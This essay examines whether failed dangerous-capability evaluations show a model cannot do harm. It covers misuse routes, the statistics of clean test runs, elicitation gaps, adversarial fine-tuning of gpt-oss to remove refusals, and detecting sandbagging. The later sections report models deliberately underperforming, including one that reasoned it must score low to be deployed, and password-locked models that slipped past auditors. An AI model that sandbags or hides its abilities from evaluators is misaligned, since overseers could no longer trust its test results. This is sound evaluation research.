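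A model that fails a realistic task can still be dangerous. Suppose a model breaks into the first machine on a simulated network, gets stuck on the second and fails the exercise. It can't run the whole attack alone, but a human attacker might have needed help only with the first machine. Failing a long task is good evidence that a model isn't dangerous on its own, but weaker evidence that people can't misuse it. The hints in Goemans and colleagues' supervised set-up let evaluators find out how little human help the model needs to succeed.

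### When someone else supplies the missing step

ProtocolQA tests whether a model can tell a correct protocol from a faulty one. Someone who can't do this will probably fail in the laboratory, but an attacker who has a working protocol doesn't need the model to recognise it. The test's questions use public protocols with artificial errors inserted, and as Ho and Berg point out, a real attacker can get the correct versions.

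The same problem affects the other tasks in Clymer and colleagues' table. A model that can't open a Mechanical Turk account could still do paid work online if a human accomplice opened the account. An attacker can get into a company's network without finding a flaw in its software if the model can write an email that tricks an employee into giving up a password. Goemans and colleagues would treat such emails as a separate risk model with its own tests, which is the right remedy as long as someone thinks of that risk model.

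For misuse, the developer should ask what a particular attacker lacks and can't easily get elsewhere. The hardest part of making a biological weapon may be manual skill or access to a laboratory, as some sceptics of AI-driven biological risk think. Written tests barely measure either. Ho and Berg take the objection seriously but note that many people already have access to laboratories, and that virologists don't seem to consider manual skill much more important than the other obstacles. Someone who has both might still lack advice, which a model can give.

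SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* defends benchmarks against such objections. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that develops tests of this kind, accepts that the link between scores and potential harm is poorly understood, but says benchmarks are better evidence than reasoning from first principles and far cheaper than laboratory trials. It puts the cost of developing a benchmark at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, compared with millions for a large uplift study. It also warns that wrongly ruling out a danger is much worse than a false alarm.

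It proposes a way to check the prerequisite premise by experiment. Researchers would occasionally run a large uplift study and record where the model's advice helped participants and where it didn't. They would then look for benchmark questions on which the model succeeds and fails in the same way. If they found such "correlates of uplift", they could use cheap tests to estimate how useful later models would be. Thresholds would then be based on what participants managed to do, although they could still be wrong for attackers unlike the participants.

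### Routes that nobody listed

All of this helps only with dangers the developer thought of. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluators will probably overlook some. Models learn from a far wider range of material than any person, and one trained on both text and genetic data might notice a biological threat that no human expert had considered. To rule out misuse, evaluators must be better than attackers at finding dangerous uses. They can have an advantage, such as access to a version of the model without safety training, but they lose most of it if attackers get the weights.

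Barnett and Thiergart are less pessimistic about misuse than about models acting on their own. Evaluators who understand the field as well as the attackers do could in principle justify their list of routes and their choice of proxies. But a model acting on its own might find a route that no human would think of and that doesn't require competence at the proxy tasks. Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify the prerequisite premise in that case.

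Their analysis is fairly encouraging for older models, because sophisticated attackers may find it easier to pursue their goals directly than to spend heavily on getting help from a model that isn't much better than people. The exception is a model that performs below human level but makes an attack possible by automating work on a huge scale. A developer deciding whether an older model is safe to deploy should therefore consider what many copies could do together, as well as what one copy can explain to one user.

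In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart recommend that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and defend them before outside experts. If the experts found the justifications inadequate, the regulator could stop development. That would be a severe penalty for a poor argument about a model with limited capabilities, but requiring publication is useful even without the penalty. Once a developer has published an assumption such as "an attacker would need the model for this step", a virologist or a hacker can judge whether it is true.

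### Scores without reasons

In practice, companies have often published scores without this reasoning. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, made this criticism in June 2025 in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He considered reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic:

- OpenAI said its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Its model o3 matched or beat experts on three of four biology tests and did well on the other. OpenAI didn't explain why it thought o3 was still below the line.
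- Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous capabilities in this area. It shared results from six multiple-choice tests without human scores, and didn't say what result would have changed its mind.
- Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold for biological weapons, and repeatedly observed that it was less capable than Claude Opus 4. As Stein-Perlman points out, a model can be weaker than Opus 4 and still be dangerous.

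His point about Sonnet 4 also weakens the case for Claude Haiku 4.5, which rested partly on a comparison with Sonnet 4.

Even a published threshold can be hard to interpret. In a trial on acquiring biological weapons, Anthropic treated a fivefold improvement over people with only the internet as a sign of significant additional risk. Ho and Berg note that the internet group scored 25%, so a fivefold improvement would be 125%. The threshold makes sense if scores could exceed 100%, but Anthropic didn't publish the range of possible scores.

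Stein-Perlman found one place where a developer openly stated the premise that passing a test is a prerequisite for a dangerous capability. Anthropic wrote that consistent success in one class of cyber challenge was "likely a minimum requirement" for a model to give meaningful help in cyber operations. It reasoned that real systems are more complex, change quickly and resist repeated attempts. This explanation is more useful than a score alone because an expert can dispute it, perhaps by arguing that a model could help by writing deceptive emails even if it failed the challenges.

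*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticizes companies for not explaining their choices, but allows that some of those choices may be justified. It also says Google DeepMind's cyber scores were low enough to suggest that its models were safe. In the comments, one reader defended very high thresholds, arguing that the tests require little long-term memory or learning and so overstate how useful a model is in practice. That may be right, but a company that believes it could say so in its report.

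### Comparing reports with a standard

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out a standard with 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A report should state, for example, which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, how humans scored, and what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion. The standard covers the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the tests.

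In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti checked the reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against 23 criteria. They chose these three because they were among the most detailed reports of that spring. Sixteen criteria were at least partly met by at least one report, and eight were fully met by at least one. The reporting on any single test met fewer criteria. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. The best result for any test was 11 of 23 in the Claude report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report.

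No report met the remaining seven criteria. None gave an example question, full details of how the evaluators prompted and equipped the model, or concrete conditions under which the developer would have dropped its conclusion. Without an example question, outsiders can't judge whether a private test measures something an attacker needs. Anthropic's report, for instance, described a private set of 33 questions on bioweapons knowledge, and readers couldn't tell whether they required recalling facts or planning.

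The Gemini results looked different once Reed and colleagues added the omitted human scores. The model beat experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison slightly favors the model, because the experts had answered a harder version of the virology test.

The o3 report shows how an easy format can hide progress. OpenAI used a version of the virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. On the harder version that SecureBio recommends, where the model must find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier version may have reached their ceiling. Such a test could mislead a developer using the EU Code's comparison, because equal scores would count as evidence that the new model was no more capable than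 the old one.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti helped write the standard they were applying, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could grade some items differently. They sent their assessments to the three companies' safety teams and considered any objections before settling the grades. They suggest that developers might leave details out because some could help attackers or competitors, and because a company that weighs all its evidence together may find it hard to commit to conditions in advance. For sensitive details, they recommend giving the full information to an independent body that can vouch for it publicly. SecureBio goes further when it assesses a company's model, publishing its own report or statement alongside the company's where disclosure is appropriate.

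All three reports came out before the standard existed, so the grades don't describe reporting in 2026. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. Still, a developer could meet all 28 criteria with a test that no attacker would need the model to pass. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues more generally that completing a documentation checklist cannot show that measurements support a claim. To show that, the developer needs an argument about what the attacker lacks, and someone who knows the field has to check it.

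## How much a run of failures proves

Suppose the experts agree that an attacker would need a model for a certain step, and the developer has a good test of that step. The argument still requires the model to fail the test. This failure premise is a claim about how often the model succeeds, and a finite run of failures can only put an upper limit on that rate.

### The bound after zero successes

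Let *p* be the chance that the model succeeds on any one attempt, and suppose the attempts are independent. The model then fails all *n* attempts with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By the usual 95% standard, evaluators reject any value of *p* that would make such a clean result less than 5% likely. The largest value they can't reject solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for large *n* the bound is close to 3/*n*.

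| Failures, with no success | Highest success rate not excluded |
|---:|---:|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

The 95% describes how reliable the method is over repeated use, not the chance that the true success rate is below this particular bound. If the true rate were 5.8%, the model would still fail all 50 attempts about one time in twenty.

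If Claude Haiku 4.5 failed one of its cybersecurity challenges in all 30 attempts, its success rate on that challenge could still be as high as 9.5%. A single success raises this upper limit considerably for a given number of attempts. If the model succeeded once in 50 attempts, its success rate could be as high as 9.1%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a security company's research lab, applies the same arithmetic to tests that count harmful outputs. A model that produces a harmful output once in a thousand attempts has a 59% chance of producing none on AdvBench, a set of 520 hostile prompts. Kaur still defends clean results as evidence against more common harms. Excluding a rate of 1% takes 299 prompts, and seven of the eight test suites in the preprint are at least that large, though none is large enough to exclude a rate of 0.1%.

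On most question sets, an older model gets many answers right, so the developer has to show that its score is below a limit. If the limit is 45% and the model scores 40%, the developer needs about 260 questions to be 95% confident that the underlying rate is below 45%. With 100 questions, the upper bound would be about 48%.

### Repeated attempts

Even a 1% success rate can be dangerous, because an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *m* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*. At 1% per attempt, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of success. At 0.1%, they give 26%.

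The number 300 also appears in the table because the two calculations use the same equation. After *n* failures, the developer can't rule out a success rate at which an attacker with *n* attempts would succeed 95% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker with *m* attempts has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, the developer needs about 58 times *m* failures. For an attacker with 300 attempts, that is roughly 17,500 failures.

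This matters most when the attacker can recognise a success and retry easily. Someone trying to exploit a program, for example, can test each suggestion on a private copy. Retrying may also help against refusals. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, points out that a model can refuse most requests and still give usable content on the few it answers.

A small chance of success matters much less when each attempt is expensive. If an attempt costs *c*, including checking the result, and succeeds with probability *p*, the attacker spends *c*/*p* on average to succeed once. At a 1% success rate, that comes to $200 if each attempt costs $2, and $1 million if the only check is a $10,000 laboratory experiment. Some failures also prevent further attempts. For example, a clumsy break-in can alert the defenders, who then close the way in.

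The number of attempts an attacker needs to complete a long task depends heavily on whether they can check each step. Suppose an attack has five steps and the model gets each one right 1% of the time. An attacker who can check each step before starting the next needs about 500 attempts at individual steps on average. If the attacker sees only the final result, all five steps must succeed in the same run, which takes ten billion runs on average. A low success rate is therefore more reassuring for a laboratory procedure with no visible intermediate results than for a hack where the attacker can see whether each step worked.

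These figures hold only if the model has the same chance of success on every attempt. An average success rate of 1% over 100 tasks could also come from a model that always solves one task and never solves the other 99, in which case retrying would not solve any more tasks. Evaluators can distinguish these cases by running each task many times.

### Questions that are not independent

Benchmark writers often produce many questions from one template, and a model that fails one of them tends to fail the rest. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of questions by 1 + (*g* − 1)*r*, where *g* is the size of each group of related questions and *r* is the correlation within a group. In Kaur's example, groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 give a divisor of 3.4. Then 300 questions carry about as much information as 88 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to roughly 3.4%.

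Sampling several responses to each prompt adds less evidence than the total number of responses suggests, and can make the result hard to interpret. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported a test with 328 prompts and five sampled responses to each. On four prompts, or 1.2%, the model gave at least one response that was judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The percentage of responses is closer to what matters in use, but readers can't calculate it because the card doesn't give the number of these responses among the 1,640 sampled.

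When an expert sends a hundred prompts and adjusts each one based on the last answer, Kaur counts them as one trial because they depend on each other. But that one trial can provide strong evidence. Suppose such a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence on whether a harm rate is 0.1% or 0.05%. To establish the 90% figure, the developer has to try the campaign on models known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them.

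Different benchmarks overlap too. In *Certifiable Evaluation*, Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues analysed the scores of 157 language models on 86 tasks and found that about eight underlying dimensions accounted for most of the pattern. Failures on ten benchmarks therefore amount to far fewer than ten independent pieces of evidence. The overlap is also useful, because a few well-chosen tests can predict scores on similar ones.

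More basically, benchmark questions aren't a random sample of what attackers would ask. Barnett and Thiergart note that a model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions should do about as well on other questions from that set, but real tasks don't come from the set. In the extreme case, a model could be dangerous only on a type of request that the benchmark leaves out and attackers always make. After 300 failures, the bound would still be 1% for tasks like those 300, but it wouldn't apply to the attackers' requests, and adding more questions of the same kind wouldn't change that.

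Kaur tried to measure the mismatch by comparing AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with about 9,000 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to each other as to the queries. Kaur concedes that this is weak evidence about misuse, because the queries came from ordinary users and real attacks may look more like the benchmarks.

So the step from the tested tasks to the harmful one depends on the prerequisite premise, which statistics can't establish. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue more generally in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* that anyone who treats a score as evidence of ability has already assumed a theory of how the two are related. The calculations also assume that the model performs as well as it can. According to *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), behavioural tests give no upper bound on the ability of a model that doesn't cooperate.

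### Comparing two models

When a developer clears a model by comparing it with an accepted one, as the EU's Code of Practice allows, both scores contain sampling error. Suppose each model answers 200 questions and gets about half of them right. The standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5/200), or 3.5 percentage points. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is 5 points, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 10 points. A new model that scores 48% against the old model's 52% could be anywhere from 14 points worse to 6 points better.

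If both models answer the same questions, the developer can reduce the margin of error by comparing them question by question. Hard questions lower both scores and easy ones raise both, so much of the error cancels out. When the scores are close, the 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(*d*/*n*), where *d* is the share of questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, and *n* is the number of questions. Two unrelated models that each score 50% would disagree on half the questions, which gives the 10-point margin again. If the models being compared disagree on only 20%, the margin falls to 6.2 points. For a 3-point margin, the developer would need about 850 questions with this method and 2,100 without it.

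Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 15 of Anthropic's 32 cybersecurity challenges, and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 22. Without pairing the two models' results on each challenge, the margin of error on this gap of 22 percentage points is about 24 points, so the gap could be chance. Pairing can change that conclusion. If Sonnet 4 solved everything Haiku 4.5 did and seven more, two equally able models would produce a split this one-sided less than 2% of the time. If Sonnet 4 alone solved ten and Haiku 4.5 alone solved three, the figure would be about 9%. The totals are the same in both cases, so a developer that relies on a comparison should publish the results for each challenge.

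Statistical models that estimate each question's difficulty together with each AI system's ability can also reduce the error. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, the American standards agency, recommends these models, which estimate uncertainty more efficiently than simple averages but need more assumptions about the data.

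Comparing two models is even harder when harmful responses are rare. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between harm rates of 0.5% and 1%. Showing that a single model's rate is below 1% takes only 299 prompts, provided none produces a harmful response.

### A formal test for absence

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose a one-sided hypothesis test. The developer chooses a safety threshold *p₀*, presumes that the model's true success rate is at least that high, and rejects the presumption only if the model succeeds rarely enough. With a threshold of 1%, rejecting the presumption takes 299 attempts if the model never succeeds and 473 if it succeeds once.

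The test can also reject a harmless model. A model with a true success rate of 0.1%, ten times below the threshold, has about a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 299 attempts. To clear such a model at least 95% of the time while keeping the 5% limit on false clearance, the developer needs 628 attempts and must allow up to two successes.

A sequential test reduces the number of attempts by checking the evidence after each one. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The evaluator calculates how much more likely the results so far are if the model is safe than if it is dangerous, and stops when this ratio is high or low enough.

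Suppose a safe model succeeds on 0.1% of attempts, a dangerous one succeeds on 1%, and the evaluator accepts a 5% chance of error in either direction. Each failure multiplies the ratio by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each success divides it by ten. The evaluator clears the model when the ratio reaches 19, which takes 326 failures in a row. Each success cancels out about 254 failures, and if the model succeeds twice within the first 185 attempts, the evaluator stops the test and judges it dangerous. A safe model would need roughly 390 attempts on average, 37% fewer than the 628 in the fixed test. This is close to the saving of up to 40% that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report for models that lack the capability.

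The evaluator has to set the stopping rule in advance. Someone who runs an ordinary test and keeps adding attempts until the result improves has a much higher chance of error than the nominal 5%. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes this problem in tests of automated driving. In robotics, *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) reports that a sequential test needed up to 40% fewer trials than the best existing methods. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI evaluators should adopt sequential testing generally, because a benchmark of fixed size is too large for some purposes and too small for others.

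Testing for several capabilities creates more chances for error. If a model is exactly at the danger threshold for each of 20 independent capabilities, and the developer tests each at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance of wrongly clearing the model on at least one. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi offer two corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so each of the 20 tests must meet a 0.25% standard. This raises the number of clean attempts needed to exclude a 1% success rate from 299 to 597. The Simes correction uses all the results together and is usually less demanding.

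These corrections matter when a developer clears each risk separately. If it releases a model only after every test clears it, a model that is dangerous in any one respect has at most a 5% chance of being released, even without them. Writing about nuclear safety, Pál and Makai warn in *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* that separate tests can still mislead when the quantities tested are related.

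A developer that runs 50 attempts can't show that the model's success rate is below 1%, even if the model fails every time. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that several published evaluations had this problem, but their abstract doesn't name the evaluations, so the criticism is hard to check. The paper appears to come from a workshop at ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference, rather than from the main programme.

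### The same limit in software

In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini argued that testing alone could not show that software met the extremely low failure rates required for some critical uses. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, testers would have to run it for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. The same mathematics applies to dangerous-capability tests, with a success by the model in place of a software failure.

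Less extreme targets can be demonstrated, but doing so takes many tests. The safety protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had a target of one failure in 10,000 demands, or occasions when the system has to act. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) puts the testing needed for 99% confidence at between 10,000 and 100,000 demands. If the system never fails during testing, the formula gives about 46,000.

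When the required rate is too low to test, the developer needs other evidence, and Kaur shows how that evidence changes how much testing is needed. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one. If it starts with even odds that the model is unsafe, the tests have to cut those odds by a factor of 100. That takes 915 clean results if "unsafe" means a harm rate of 1% and "safe" means 0.5%. But if the regulator already puts the odds that the model is unsafe at 1 to 99, it needs almost no further evidence. Such odds may be the starting point for a model far behind the frontier, but the developer has to justify them from what it knows about the model's size, training and general ability.

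## Whether the model could not do the task or was not brought to do it

The calculations so far count every failed attempt as evidence that the model lacks an ability. But a model can also fail because of weak elicitation, trained refusals or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Running more attempts with the same set-up doesn't rule out any of these causes. For example, a model that refuses every question about pathogens will keep refusing however many more it is asked.

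### Why testers need an advantage

The elicitation gap is the highest score that any user will later get from a model minus the score that testers get before release. The inability argument depends on the users' highest score, but the developer knows only the testers' score. So the developer must either leave a margin between the testers' score and the dangerous level that is at least as large as the gap, or shrink the gap by giving testers advantages that users won't have.

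One such advantage is a version of the model without refusal training. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, and tested the larger one on long questions about creating biological threats. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the released version scored zero because it refused to answer. After further training to stop it refusing and make it better at biology, the model scored above the experts' baseline of about 20%.

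Better tools can make a similar difference. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In November 2025, METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's own scaffolding. With OpenAI's Codex scaffolding, the estimate was under an hour. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks weren't identical, but a tester who used only Codex would have gotten an estimate less than 40% as long.

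Faulty tests also lower scores. METR read failed runs and identified seven problematic tasks, some of which were ambiguous or required tools the model didn't have. Without those tasks, the time horizon rose to 3 hours 28 minutes.

Testers can check whether they gave a model enough computing power by plotting its score against the amount it used. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt, and found only modest gains after the first 5 million. A curve that flattens like this suggests that more computing power alone wouldn't change the result, although it might if the model also had different tools.

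Even good testers can have little time. METR got access to an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November and to a newer one on 7 November. On 12 November, it learned that a bug might have affected the newer version and that it should ideally repeat its tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later.

Ten testers working full time for two weeks put in 800 hours. If 100,000 users later spend an hour each trying to get more out of the model, they put in 125 times as many. Most of that effort will be duplicated, but users share the tricks that work, and they will have tools that didn't exist during testing. Testers can't match those hours, so they have to make up for them with access that users lack, such as the ability to retrain the model.

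### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

If the developer publishes the weights, users can retrain the model too. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), ordinary tests of an open-weight model give only a lower bound on its worst-case abilities, and developers should consider it necessary to test the model after hostile fine-tuning before release. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is the strongest published attempt at such testing. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, was newly trained but behind the frontier, with general abilities close to those of OpenAI's o4-mini.

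Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, relevant data and millions of dollars for computing. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could train an existing one much further. The researchers then took the attacker's role, using OpenAI's own training methods. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero. They also trained one version to be as good as possible at biology with a web browser, and another at cyberattack. OpenAI did not release either version.

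The main comparison was with o3, a stronger OpenAI model available only through the company's servers. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets a capability threshold called High, which in biology means being able to give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, so a model weaker than o3 should also be below it. For the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusal training.

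The table combines results from the study and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Test | Human baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against the baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on biological threats | about 20% (experts) | Above | Below |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | Above | Below |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% (experts' consensus) | Below | One point above |
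| ProtocolQA, with written answers | 54% (experts) | Below | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench (unpublished protocols) | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | Below | Below |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | None | – | Three points below |
| Attacks on simulated networks, unaided | None | – | Both 0% |

SecureBio ran four more biology tests and found that, on average, the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3. The fine-tuned model also scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model, when both could browse the web.

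The study and the model card disagree on some details. The card ranks o3 first on the tacit-knowledge test. It also reports that no model could attack any of the simulated networks even with hints, while Wallace and colleagues write that the models scored zero unless they had hints. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss and the card used the release version, which might explain the first difference.

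In biology, the extra training helped a lot, mostly by removing refusals and teaching the model to use the browser. It barely helped in cybersecurity, because the original model had never refused those tasks and the browser rarely gave it anything useful. Most of the model's failures there came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches. None of the other methods the researchers tried added more than four percentage points.

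Repeated attempts would have raised the cyber score further. Wallace and colleagues estimate from a fitted curve that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. They think a well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

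OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the High capability level in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI also compared it with three existing open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. On most of the biology tests, at least one of them came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues therefore expected the release to add little to what attackers could already do, and OpenAI published the weights.

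OpenAI had not fine-tuned the other open models it compared with gpt-oss, so it probably underestimated how dangerous they could become and overstated how much danger gpt-oss would add. But it also warns that a series of such releases could gradually bring open models to the High capability level.

The study reports the highest scores that one very capable team reached in a limited time, which are not strictly an upper bound. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that larger datasets, more elaborate scaffolding or further training on the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out might raise the scores, and the model card still describes the cyber results as likely lower bounds. In cybersecurity, the scores are probably close to what a real attacker could reach, because a large effort changed them so little. The biology scores changed much more, so it is harder to be confident that they had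 stopped rising.

According to METR, o3 was also close to the High threshold in biology, and in July 2025 OpenAI began treating a newer product, ChatGPT agent, as High. A model that scores a little below o3 is therefore close to the level that concerned OpenAI.

### METR's review of the method

OpenAI asked outside experts to review its plan before it ran the final experiments on gpt-oss. One of them, METR, made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out in 14 business days with data it could obtain. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or the decision to publish the weights. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the text of the account METR published in October 2025. METR says it kept its conclusions but removed, at OpenAI's request, a reference to differences between the draft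 study and the published one.

Several of METR's recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 hadn't beaten the experts. Whether a model counted as High therefore seemed to depend heavily on this test. METR asked for more checks on it and for training data that resembled it more closely. OpenAI fixed a version that had overestimated performance, reran all the models, and trained gpt-oss on protocols with deliberate errors. It also added TroubleshootingBench, which uses protocols that experts wrote from their own laboratory work and that aren't available online.

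The model card describes three urgent recommendations from the outside reviewers that OpenAI did not adopt:

- *Drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds*, because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI replied that the test gave a safety signal that no other test provided, and that dropping it would leave a major gap.
- *Use stronger scaffolding in every evaluation*, by letting the model produce several attempts and keeping the best. OpenAI had tried this in some experiments and expected little gain from repeating it everywhere.
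- *Measure open and closed models in combination*, since an attacker could use a closed model for whatever it doesn't refuse and an open one for the rest. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refuse its harmless proxy tasks, so the experiment would reveal little about real malicious ones.

The last reply makes a reasonable point about the experiment, but it leaves the risk unmeasured. An open model that fails most of a task could still supply the one part that a closed model refuses to give.

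METR's main remaining objection was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High. OpenAI first answered that it makes a holistic judgement from test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised this again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share or explain them, or describe how it had registered them. Outsiders can therefore see roughly how well the fine-tuned model did, but not how well it would have had to do for OpenAI to call it High.

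METR counts five of its six urgent recommendations as implemented and the sixth, on criteria, as partly addressed. Its table lists eight of all 17 recommendations as implemented, while OpenAI counted nine. METR notes that the review excluded anyone with more resources than the attacker OpenAI imagined. For example, a biology start-up might retrain the model heavily for legitimate research and then publish the result for others to build on.

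### Models that hide what they can do

Better tools and more training work on a model that responds to them, but a sandbagging model may hold back anyway.

In the early experiments, researchers told or trained models to underperform deliberately. In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues told models to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information. According to *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), the researchers showed that frontier models could do badly on dangerous-capability tests while keeping their general performance. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical account of this field, describes another experiment in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the answers right. The model scored lower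 than it did without the warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

Such experiments show that a model can sandbag when instructed to or when given an obvious incentive, but not that it would sandbag without either.

Other researchers have hidden abilities through password-locking, which means training a model to do badly unless its prompt contains a particular password. They can use the password to confirm that the ability is still there, so these models are useful for testing detection methods. One such method is to add random noise to the model, and *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) credits Tice and colleagues with using it to recover hidden abilities in 2024.

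*Below-Chance Blindness* tries a method from clinical psychology, where examiners use multiple-choice tests to catch people who fake memory loss. A person who knows none of the answers will guess, and will get about 25 right on 100 four-option questions. A score of 17 or lower would happen by chance less than 5% of the time, so it suggests that the person knows the right answers and is avoiding them. But when the researchers told small language models to underperform, the test would have missed it, because the models tended to favour certain answer positions, such as always choosing the same letter, instead of avoiding the correct answers.

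### A contest between hiders and testers

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on detection. It describes a contest run by the UK's AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of which were password-locked to underperform. The other team had to find out which models had been made to underperform, and on which tasks.

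The two sandbagging models were versions of Llama-3.3-70B that the team had trained to imitate the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. One question listed musical instruments among some furniture and asked how many instruments there were. With the password, the model correctly answered 11. Without it, the model answered 8, because it counted the five trombones as one and made another mistake in its total. The smaller model made similar mistakes and answered 6.

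In the first phase, the testers had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and look for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and named one of the sandbaggers, Cedar, as the only model anyone should deploy.

In the second phase, they had 80 more person-hours and could train the models. When they trained Cedar on a single correct demonstration of a task, its score rose sharply, and they identified it as a sandbagger. They also stopped suspecting one of the honest models. But they cleared the other sandbagger, Oak, which hid its ability only on cybersecurity challenges, and their total was still only two out of five. They had run out of time to train Oak on those challenges. Later analysis suggested that doing so would have exposed it.

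Taylor and colleagues distinguish between detecting sandbagging and removing it. Training on one correct demonstration restored full performance in both sandbagging models every time, but it sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so a rise in score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. An inability argument depends on removal. If the model still fails after the training, the developer has better evidence that it can't do the task. If it now succeeds, the developer can't argue that it is unable, whatever the reason for the earlier failure.

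Training restored the hidden performance only when it used demonstrations of the task being tested, not when it used other tasks or taught the models to stop refusing. The main contest also included only two sandbaggers, both built from the same model and tested on tasks with clear right answers. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags for reasons of its own and resists the training.

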